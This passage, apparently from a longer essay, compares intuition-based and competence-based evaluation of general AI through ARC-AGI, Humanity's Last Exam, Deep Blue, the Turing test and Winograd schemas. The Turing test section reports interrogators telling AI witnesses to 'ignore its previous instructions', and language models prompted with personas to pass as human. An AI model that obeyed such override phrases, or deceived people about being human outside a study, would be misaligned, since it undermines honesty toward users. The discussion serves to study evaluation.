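# Intuition-Based and Competence-Based Evaluation of General AI

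## Two ways of testing for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do, as opposed to a system for one job, such as filtering spam. Some authors emphasize the pursuit of many goals in many settings, while others emphasize the capacity to act alone and learn from experience. None of these definitions includes a way to measure general intelligence. To judge how general a system is, researchers have to choose something for it to do and interpret the result, and they have done this in two main ways.

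The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles made of small coloured grids. In one such puzzle, the test-taker sees three pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the left-hand grid of each pair into the right-hand one. The rule might be to fill each closed blue outline with yellow. The test-taker also sees a fourth grid without a partner, and has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid. The finished grid has no practical use. The puzzle exists because its makers believe that inferring a rule from a few examples takes intelligence, and that a system that can do it here can probably do it elsewhere.

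A bookkeeper at a small firm might have a month of bank statements and a ledger that disagree by 412 euros. Somebody may have entered an invoice twice or forgotten to record a bank fee. The bookkeeper has to find each discrepancy, correct the errors, and ask about anything the documents can't explain. An evaluator can test an AI system on this work without deciding whether bookkeeping takes intelligence. The test is whether the system balances the books, and whether it does so again the next month when the errors are different.

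The grid puzzle is an intuition-based test because its makers chose tasks that they believe require intelligence to solve. It is also synthetic, meaning that the tasks were invented for testing and have no other use. Intuition-based tests are usually synthetic, but chess is an exception because people played it for centuries before anyone tried it on a machine. Giving a system the accounts is competence-based evaluation, which judges a system by whether it reliably carries out real tasks, regardless of how it works internally.

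### Hawkins's argument

In *Improving AGI Evaluation* (2025), John Hawkins argues for competence-based evaluation. According to Hawkins, researchers have mostly turned their intuitions about intelligence into synthetic tasks, and these tasks "have performed poorly in the history of AI". Hawkins argues that evaluators should instead test whether a system can robustly do the kind of work an AGI would do as a digital employee.

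Hawkins notes that people want agents that can do arbitrary human jobs, yet evaluate them on narrow individual tasks. A few older proposals had tried to close this gap, including Steve Wozniak's challenge to make a cup of coffee and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do an entire human job. Hawkins removes the need for a body by considering only work that a person could do entirely at a computer, and borrows the checks that data scientists run before a bank or an insurer relies on a model.

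Hawkins briefly reviews the history of testing with games, conversation, batteries of cognitive tasks and IQ-style puzzles, and observes that AI systems now perform many of these tasks routinely while still falling short of what people expect from an AGI. The reasons Hawkins gives are that the systems cannot do a complete human job and that researchers suspect much of their performance comes from memorised training data. The paper contains no experiment and does not record case by case how the older tests did, so the claim that they "performed poorly" still needs to be checked against the cases.

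The word "competence" can mislead readers who know it from linguistics. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have used it to mean a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and "performance" to mean what the speaker actually produces, including slips and memory lapses. Performance can therefore hide competence. Hawkins uses "competence" in almost the opposite sense. A system shows it by doing the work repeatedly, and an ability that never appears in the results does not count.

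In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, José Hernández-Orallo argues that evaluators should test AI for abilities, which are potential capacities such as spatial or verbal reasoning, rather than skills, which are effective competences such as programming in Python. His reason is that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. He points out that robots had been cleaning floors in people's homes for years, yet no robot could properly clear a table full of objects.

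The same chapter helps explain why job tests work better on people. An examiner who assesses a lorry driver at the wheel leaves many abilities unchecked, such as whether the candidate can understand an order from the boss. It is safe to assume that a human candidate has these abilities, but it may not be safe with an AI system, which can do the hard part of a job and fail at something that no examiner would think to check. Hawkins would presumably answer that the test should cover the whole job, so that nothing has to be assumed. That is a fair reply, but it means that competence-based evaluation would take much more work than the single set of accounts suggests, and it leaves open how far success in one job carries over to the next.

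### A difference of degree

Whoever builds a test from real tasks has to decide to include bookkeeping and leave out plumbing, how untidy the receipts should be, and how many errors a passing set of books may contain. Each of these decisions reflects a view of what matters in general ability. Hawkins concedes most of this, citing earlier work: even an evaluation that simply compares machines with people involves choosing data, and some theory of intelligence guides the choice.

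Hawkins's own proposals blur the categories. One is a simulated office job in which the system processes documents according to a manual whose rules occasionally conflict, and has to notice when a case needs more information or a manager's decision. This is close in spirit to the accounts, but no client is waiting for the documents and the evaluator has planted the conflicts, so it is a synthetic test by the definitions above. It also relies partly on intuition, since the evaluator included the conflicts because handling uncertainty seems like a mark of good judgment.

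Most existing tests fall somewhere along this range. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) for large language models. They sorted the tasks by how far they were from real use.

| Kind of task | Example | Share of benchmarks using it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete real-world task | Writing a correct database query from a request in plain language | under 10% |
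| Partly real task | Shopping errands collected from real people, carried out on a mock website | 32.3% |
| Representative task | Exam-style science questions | 36.9% |
| Constructed task | Reading invented conversations and answering questions about what the speakers believe | 40.7% |

The shares overlap because many benchmarks mix several kinds of task; 28.5% used only constructed tasks. The review supports Hawkins's complaint that the field relied heavily on constructed tasks, at least from 2018 to 2024, the years the review covers. Practice has since changed. Knowledge work and coding made up half the weight of the fifth version of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, announced in October.

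### Humanity's Last Exam

Exams made up of expert questions are the hardest tests to classify. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes tasks such as translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, saying how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird, and identifying the closed syllables in a passage of Biblical Hebrew.

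The exam's questions resemble the grid puzzle in that nobody outside the exam needs the answers, such as the tendon count. Yet some scholars read Palmyrene for a living, and a system that reads it correctly has done some of their work. But an epigrapher also decides which inscriptions deserve attention, argues with colleagues about a damaged letter and writes up the result, while an exam question is already written and has one answer that a grader can check. The exam therefore samples professional knowledge much more than professional work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) states that a high score would not on its own suggest artificial general intelligence.

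Scores rose quickly from the original paper's best result on the full set, 8.0% by OpenAI's o1. *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam* (McKenna, 2025) reported that an OpenAI agent that searches the web had reached 26% by February 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, against 67.7% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the score table in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Riemer and Peter's January 2026 headline that AI was failing the exam was out of date by the end of that year.

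Both the first and last scores in that climb are easy to misread. The organisers tested candidate questions on leading models and discarded those the models could answer, so the initial 8% was low by construction. It measured performance on questions chosen to defeat models of that generation, not the share of expert knowledge those models had.

Access to tools raises the scores at the upper end. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document in which a company describes how it tested a new model) that shares its title with the test, lists the tools as web search, page retrieval, code execution, and a way of condensing earlier material so that the model could keep working. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on the test without tools and 64.7% with them. That difference of about eight points is far too small to explain a rise from 8% to 74%.

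Such tools are part of the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions during a test. The harness can change a score substantially. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a recent ARC-AGI test, with the standard harness and 97.7% with the provider's own. When two models are tested with different harnesses, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the harnesses rather than the models.

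A model with web search may also find the answers online, since the exam's questions are public and people discuss them there. Anthropic blocked known sources of answers, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. A related problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can turn a test of reasoning into a test of recall. Partly for this reason, Phan and colleagues kept a set of questions private, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers. Tests based on real work can be contaminated too, since a published set of accounts and its solution can end up in the training data as easily as a published puzzle.

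### Three charges, and saturation

People who say that intuition-based tests have underperformed may be making any of three criticisms, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

One objection is that the test produces false passes, in which a system passes without the ability the test is supposed to measure. If a program solves grid puzzles by searching a large catalogue of rules that its programmers wrote, its score is no evidence that it can infer a new kind of rule. A false pass is harder to prove than it looks, because it requires separate evidence that the ability is missing, for instance that the system fails when the same problem comes in a slightly different form. Hawkins notes that people keep revising their view of whether a task requires intelligence, but it is circular to conclude that a task never required it just because a machine has passed.

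The opposite charge is that a test produces false failures, in which a system has the ability but fails anyway, perhaps because the instructions confused it or the answer required an awkward format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can add difficulty of their own. Anyone making this charge has to show the system using the ability elsewhere.

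Both charges concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Researchers often don't address it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a field that mostly reports benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a good score on mathematics problems becomes "mathematical reasoning" without further argument. In Bean and colleagues' sample, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

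The remaining charge is that the scores had weak predictive validity, meaning that they were poor predictors of how well a system would do useful work. The outcome a test score is meant to predict is called the criterion. For an employer, it might be the number of accounts reconciled correctly in a month. Checking the charge requires measuring both the score and the criterion for enough systems to see whether the two are correlated.

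Whether a test measures the ability it is named for and whether it predicts useful work are separate questions. A puzzle might measure abstract reasoning well but predict bookkeeping performance poorly, if systems fail at bookkeeping because they lose track of long documents. A test might also predict useful work without measuring the ability in its title, because developers who build better systems tend to improve everything at once. An employer could reasonably keep using such a test, but a scientist who wanted to know whether machines can reason could not. Each case from chess onward therefore has to be judged separately on false passes, false failures and forecasts.

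A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, explains that the exam was made because models were scoring more than 90% on MMLU, an older and very popular exam. A saturated test may still have measured the right thing within its range, although critics often count saturation as a failure.

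Tests built from realistic tasks also go out of date. The legacy evaluations listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* include Humanity's Last Exam, which was replaced by a refined version of 1,000 questions, and several other exams. They also include Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line, and FrontierCode 1.1, which tests programming work. Artificial Analysis may have dropped some of these only because a newer version came out, so the list does not prove that all of them were saturated. But a test made of real work still reaches its ceiling once systems can do all the work in it, which is what its makers hoped for if the work was a good sample.

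## Chess as a test of intelligence

Chess was an attractive early test for machines because it has exact rules and a clear result, and people who play it well have a reputation for thinking hard. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explained how a general-purpose computer could play a tolerable game, in the same year that Alan Turing proposed his conversation test. Shannon chose chess partly for convenience, since it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. He also noted that people generally believed skilful play required thinking, so a program that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow the concept of thinking.

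Shannon thought a chess program might have no practical importance in itself, but he hoped it would lead to other machines, including ones that could route telephone calls, translate between languages and orchestrate a melody. So researchers had two hopes for chess, that a machine that played well would be thinking and that learning to build it would teach people how to build much else.

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were writing a chess program of their own at the time.

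Later researchers often called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, John McCarthy (1989) credits the phrase to the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to placate physicists who complained about the computer time he spent on a chess match. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed in two weeks, cost little to feed, and yield findings that apply to other animals. McCarthy wanted chess to serve AI in the same way, but by 1989 he thought it had not. Most people building chess programs were competitors or makers of commercial machines, who had little reason to publish how their programs worked.

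### Hofstadter's prediction

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds and formal systems, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. If there were programs that could, he wrote, they would be "programs of general intelligence". Such a program might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry.

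Hofstadter stated the belief behind the test unusually clearly. If he was right, only a program with general intelligence could beat the world champion, so a victory would be good evidence of general intelligence. A program that played at that level but could do nothing else would prove him wrong.

### How Deep Blue won

Shannon's paper already contained the basic method. In a typical position a player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. No computer can examine them all. A program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, which Shannon proposed to do with a formula of this form:

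f(P) = Σ wᵢ(nᵢ − nᵢ′)

For each feature i of the position P, such as the number of rooks, nᵢ is White's count, nᵢ′ is Black's, and wᵢ is the weight Shannon gave the feature. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn lowers its side's score by half a point, and each available move raises it by a tenth of a point. The king has a weight of 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

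The program then works backwards. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's example, White's three moves therefore score +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first.

Shannon expected a program to be slow and weak if it examined every line to the same depth. He recommended following forceful moves further and ignoring pointless ones. People are far more selective than that. Shannon describes an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move.

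IBM's Deep Blue combined selective search with high speed. It lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. The winning machine, described in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), had 480 purpose-built chess chips. During the 1997 match it averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. The commonly quoted figure of 200 million, given, for example, in *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001), is close to its speed in quiet positions. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves and followed forcing sequences further.

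Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, compared with the handful of terms in Shannon's formula. The team created and tuned most of these patterns by hand, and added many after studying the 1996 games and test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. One rule gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if the pawn might soon clear the file by capturing something. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

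Deep Blue also drew on stored chess knowledge. Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games biased the machine towards moves that experts had favoured. Its endgame databases covered every position with five or fewer pieces, but they mattered little against Kasparov because only one game in 1997 came close to needing them.

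### Why the skill stayed in chess

Almost everything that made Deep Blue strong was specific to chess. Its chips generated moves on what was in effect a silicon chessboard, and its 8,000 patterns described rooks, pawns and exposed kings. The search method was general, but it needs a complete list of legal moves, the exact result of each one and a formula for scoring positions. Bookkeepers have none of these when a client's records disagree. They first have to work out what might have gone wrong, and some of the actions they could take, such as telephoning the client, have results that nobody can calculate in advance.

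Deep Blue could not adapt itself to another task either. Shannon had recognized in 1950 that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so people would have to improve the program. Engineers and grandmasters studied Deep Blue's 1996 defeat and put what they learned into the next set of chips.

In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out how little Deep Blue could do even within chess. It could not explain what checkmate was or say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, though a child who has just learned the rules can do both. Davis considered Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", but thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the individual moves to work out where the machine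 was weak. Deep Blue had no such ability, but the 1997 result showed that a machine could beat the champion without it.

McCarthy had found a small example of the same thing in 1989. In a 1974 thesis, Hans Berliner had used an endgame position to show that chess programs needed a global strategy. The white king has to walk around a wall of pawns and capture one from the far side, while the black king is tied down guarding against another pawn. A person can see this plan without calculating every move, but a program that searched only five half-moves ahead would miss it. When McCarthy asked entrants in that year's computer championship to try the position, every program solved it by brute force within twenty seconds. When he added spare white pawns, one program took longer with two than with one. A person who had seen the plan could mostly ignore the added pawns, so the delay suggests that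 the program was spending its time on irrelevant moves.

Go seemed to be a better test because brute force was hopeless there. McCarthy thought that a Go program would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse each separately, which would take completely different research from computer chess. He put the best Go program twenty levels behind the human champion, and the best chess program only three. Between 2015 and 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players. It still searched, but it used neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, so nobody had to write thousands of patterns by hand. This method transferred to other problems much better than Deep Blue's. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, and in 2024 AlphaProof applied similar learning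 to mathematical proofs that a computer could check. But DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the Go network could not play chess. The method also needs a fast, automatic way to tell success from failure, which is available for games and formal proofs but not for much office work.

### The AI effect

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Kasparov lost the rematch. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story carried in The Spokesman-Review in February 1996, quotes him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He now believed that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He still thought that music and literature required a soul.

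People often call this kind of revision the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Critics see it as moving the goalposts. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter himself holds that people downgrade a skill once machines acquire it, to preserve human distinction. A friend of the article's writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

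The other reading is that people learned something about chess. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compares Deep Blue to a mechanical calculator. People need their minds to do arithmetic, but nobody concludes that a calculator has a mind, only that arithmetic can be done without one. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) makes a similar point about tests that set a single task. These tests are based on the assumption that the task requires general intelligence, which a better understanding of intelligence may show to be false.

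Whether somebody has moved the goalposts depends on what they accepted beforehand and why they changed their mind. The philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue in 1996 as a "hunk of junk", but he had long argued that machines could not think and had never offered chess as a test. Simon, who in 1957 had predicted a computer world champion within ten years, kept to his standard and said that Deep Blue was thinking. Hofstadter did abandon a test he had accepted, but he had also described what a winning program would be like, and Deep Blue was nothing like that. He therefore had good reason to give up on chess, but his new confidence in music and literature rested on the same kind of intuition that had just proved wrong about chess.

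Deep Blue's reliance on search does not show that it lacked intelligence. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) objects to critics who called the machine unintelligent because it searched "blindly". He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that a single neuron's activity looks just as blind. He also compares Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but draws the opposite conclusion from Hofstadter's. Denying that the machine really thinks about chess, he says, is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. McDermott did call Deep Blue unintelligent, but his reason was its narrowness, since it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

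McDermott's argument is stronger because anyone can check it by giving the machine a different task. The same argument cannot be used to dismiss a current language model as another Deep Blue, because such a model can explain checkmate, answer the question about the bishop and then help with the accounts.

Hawkins suggests that people keep changing what counts as intelligence partly because benchmarks emphasise performance over method. This explanation is awkward for someone who wants to judge systems by their work, because competence-based evaluation also ignores method.

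### Which charges chess supports

Chess produced a false pass as a test of general intelligence. Deep Blue met the standard that Hofstadter and others had set, but there is separate evidence that it lacked the general ability they expected. The result was still valid as a test of chess, since the machine played at the level of a world champion.

Conversely, a system with general intelligence can fail a chess test, though this objection is less interesting. Most people would lose badly to Kasparov, and many intelligent people have never learned the rules.

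Chess strength was also a poor guide to whether a machine could do useful work, although the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Machines like Deep Blue could only play chess, so nobody could measure how well their chess strength predicted performance on other tasks. Shannon also hoped that chess research would lead to other machines, but whether it did is harder to judge. Game-tree search became a standard technique, but modern machine translation came from learning patterns in large collections of text.

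A real job would not necessarily have been a better test than chess. McCarthy describes MYCIN, an early medical program that was proficient at diagnosing bacterial infections. This is skilled, useful work, but MYCIN had no concept of a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital. Users could not ask it what to give a patient whose symptoms matched those of someone who had died the day before.

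## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas

Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, and in 1950 he replaced it with a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that an interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room, knowing them only as X and Y, and then has to say which is which. The machine is meant to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator.

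The questions can be about poetry, the weather or chess, so the machine must be able to discuss almost any topic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing treated success in this game as sufficient to show that a machine thinks, but not as necessary, since an intelligent machine might still play badly and fail.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Scholars disagree about whether he also meant this as a pass mark. Some say that a machine passes only if interrogators do no better than guessing. Others ask whether the machine fools people as often as a man pretending to be a woman does in the parlour game Turing used to introduce the idea. By 1952 Turing was more cautious and said that a machine would take at least a hundred years to pass.

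### What the Loebner Prize rewarded

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on Turing's game. Its entries never came near the standard Turing had in mind, and their programmers were competing for a smaller prize for the best program of the year. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), describe transcripts full of puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, with hardly any direct answers to questions. The contest rewarded evasion because judges had five minutes, and a program that kept changing the subject could use up most of that time without understanding anything.

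The program PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991. When another program, Eugene Goostman, fooled a third of its judges in 2014, some people announced that it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these trials were far too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, ran much larger trials. They started with a simpler game in which a judge talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing* reports that judges in the 2023 version took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 41% of its games, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, in 27%. They recognised real people as human only 63% of the time, because they expected the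 machines to be good and grew suspicious of everyone. Jones said such a low human score made it unclear what a machine would have to score to pass.

Turing's original game avoids this difficulty because every interrogator compares a machine with a real person. If the interrogators can't tell them apart, they will choose the machine as the human about half the time. Jones and Bergen first reported results from this three-party version in 2025 and gave the full account in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

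Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI witness at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

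The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models only minimal instructions, which said that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and included the rules and some recent news. For others, they added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

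| Machine | Persona | Chosen as human by students | Chosen as human by Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real person. The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators were not just guessing, and they picked the human over ELIZA in 77% of games.

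That figure also shows how lenient Turing's 70% would be as a pass mark. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 without the persona 64% of the time and LLaMa 62% of the time, so both models met Turing's forecast even though they lost most of their games. Prolific workers correctly identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 73% of the time, so it missed the forecast by only three points.

Interrogators were no better at spotting the language models when games lasted 15 minutes instead of five. In a replication, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games that all lasted the full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. Nobody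 in these studies was chosen for expertise, and Jones and Bergen suggest that specialists, or conversations lasting hours, might produce a different result.

### What the interrogators were looking for

Turing imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet or setting a chess problem. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried either.

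When interrogators explained their choices, they mostly mentioned a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Ignorance was one of the more reliable clues, since a witness who lacked knowledge that any AI should have was probably a person. A language model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge, whereas Turing's machine would have had to show that it was clever enough to be human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

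GPT-4.5 won 36% of its Turing test games without instructions to adopt a persona and 73% with them. The instructions can hardly have doubled the model's intelligence, so this result is the best evidence that winning depends on more than intelligence. Bergen points out that the models could act like people but were worse at working out for themselves how to do it, which arguably takes more intelligence.

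Jones and Bergen don't accept that the models won by simple tricks. They argue that a machine can fail for a superficial reason, but to pass it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This is a good defence of the result as a measure of humanlikeness, but it doesn't show that seeming human takes intelligence. The comparison was also a little uneven, because nobody had coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

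### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could talk exactly like a person and have no intelligence. His imaginary machine works from an enormous table of conversations. The number of possible typed conversations of a limited length is finite, so in principle programmers could write down every one in which the machine's replies make sense. The machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything said so far and types the next line from it. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who wrote the table.

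The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the reply that no such table could exist in the actual world, and that Turing was writing about machines people could build. A rough calculation supports this. In the 15-minute games, a typical interrogator sent about 11 messages. If there were a million things to say at each turn, the table would need about 10⁶⁶ replies, but the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far too few to store a reply to every possible conversation, so it must produce its replies from patterns that many conversations share.

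Block could accept all of this, because his claim was about what behaviour proves in principle. The calculation shows only that a real machine needs a more compact method. We can't tell from the conversation alone whether a given method counts as intelligence.

Block's argument also applies to tests of real work. In principle, a machine could look up its answers in a table that contains the corrected ledger for every possible set of bank statements. That would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the machine understood accounting, but not to an employer who got reliable books from it.

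### A test without small talk

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted to keep Turing's emphasis on behaviour without requiring a machine to pretend to be a person. A machine playing Turing's game has to invent personal details, such as its height and parents, and Levesque and colleagues thought it should be able to show it was thinking without doing so. They also wanted a test that didn't need expert judges. Their alternative, the Winograd schema challenge, is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis on language understanding contained the original example.

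A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. One might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big, and the answer is obviously the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

Most readers work out what "it" refers to without noticing. The grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either object. A reader has to supply the knowledge that one thing fits inside another only if it is smaller. Since the trophy is the one going in, "too big" must describe the trophy and "too small" the suitcase. Other schemas depend on knowledge of people, such as why a town council might refuse a permit to demonstrators who advocate violence.

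The pairs also guarded against shortcuts. The test used only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the noun closest to the pronoun would be right for one version and wrong for the other, so on average it would score 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque and colleagues also rejected pairs that a program could solve from the words alone. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", the word "fast" suggests the racecar, so they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of text would not help much in solving it.

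They believed that a system would need commonsense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else to pass. The strongest version of their claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would almost certainly be thinking in the full sense. They preferred a weaker version, that it would be doing something we would say shows thinking in people.

The first warning about the schemas came in February 2011, when Douglas Hofstadter emailed Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them. Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess as a test of intelligence, predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) reprint the email in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and say that Hofstadter was right.

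### From chance to 90%

The only formal contest took place in July 2016. The organisers, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, report a best score of 58% on their web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which has the same title as the 2012 paper. The first round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts. Nobody did well enough to win a prize, so the organisers didn't hold the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas.

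Researchers then mostly used a published set of 273 Winograd sentences, on which the 2016 winner scored 53%. People scored 92% on part of the set in one study and 96.5% on the whole set in another.

| Year | System | Trained on similar pronoun problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program using web searches | no | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language models | no | 63.7% |
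| 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% |

Most of the earlier programs tried to work the way people seemed to, by analyzing the sentence, looking up relevant facts and reasoning from them. One such program solved 84% of the sentences when its makers supplied the analysis and the background facts by hand, but under half when software did the analysis.

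Language models made this unnecessary. A language model learns from large amounts of text how likely one word is to follow or fit among others. To answer the trophy question, a researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and have the model calculate which sentence is more probable, without having to give the model any facts about containers.

The highest score in 2019 also required fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned RoBERTa, a Facebook model trained on general text, on about 40,000 new pronoun problems. Levesque and his colleagues had provided no training set because they wanted to test systems that were said to understand pronouns already. Kocijan and colleagues repeat that there is no point in training a program specifically to solve Winograd schemas.

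### What WinoGrande showed

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced the new training problems in *WinoGrande*. They doubted that a score of around 90% meant that machines had common sense. Earlier researchers had found that 37 of the 273 original sentences, or about 13.5%, contained word associations that gave the answer away. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can pick the roof without knowing what happened.

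These sentences alone can't explain the high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that people who write many problems fall into habits, which leave subtler patterns that no human reader would notice.

They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, had other workers check them, and kept about 53,000 questions. They then used a filter called AfLite to look for hidden patterns. It worked in rounds:

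1. RoBERTa, after a little training on 6,000 of the questions, turned each of the others into a list of numbers that summarised it.
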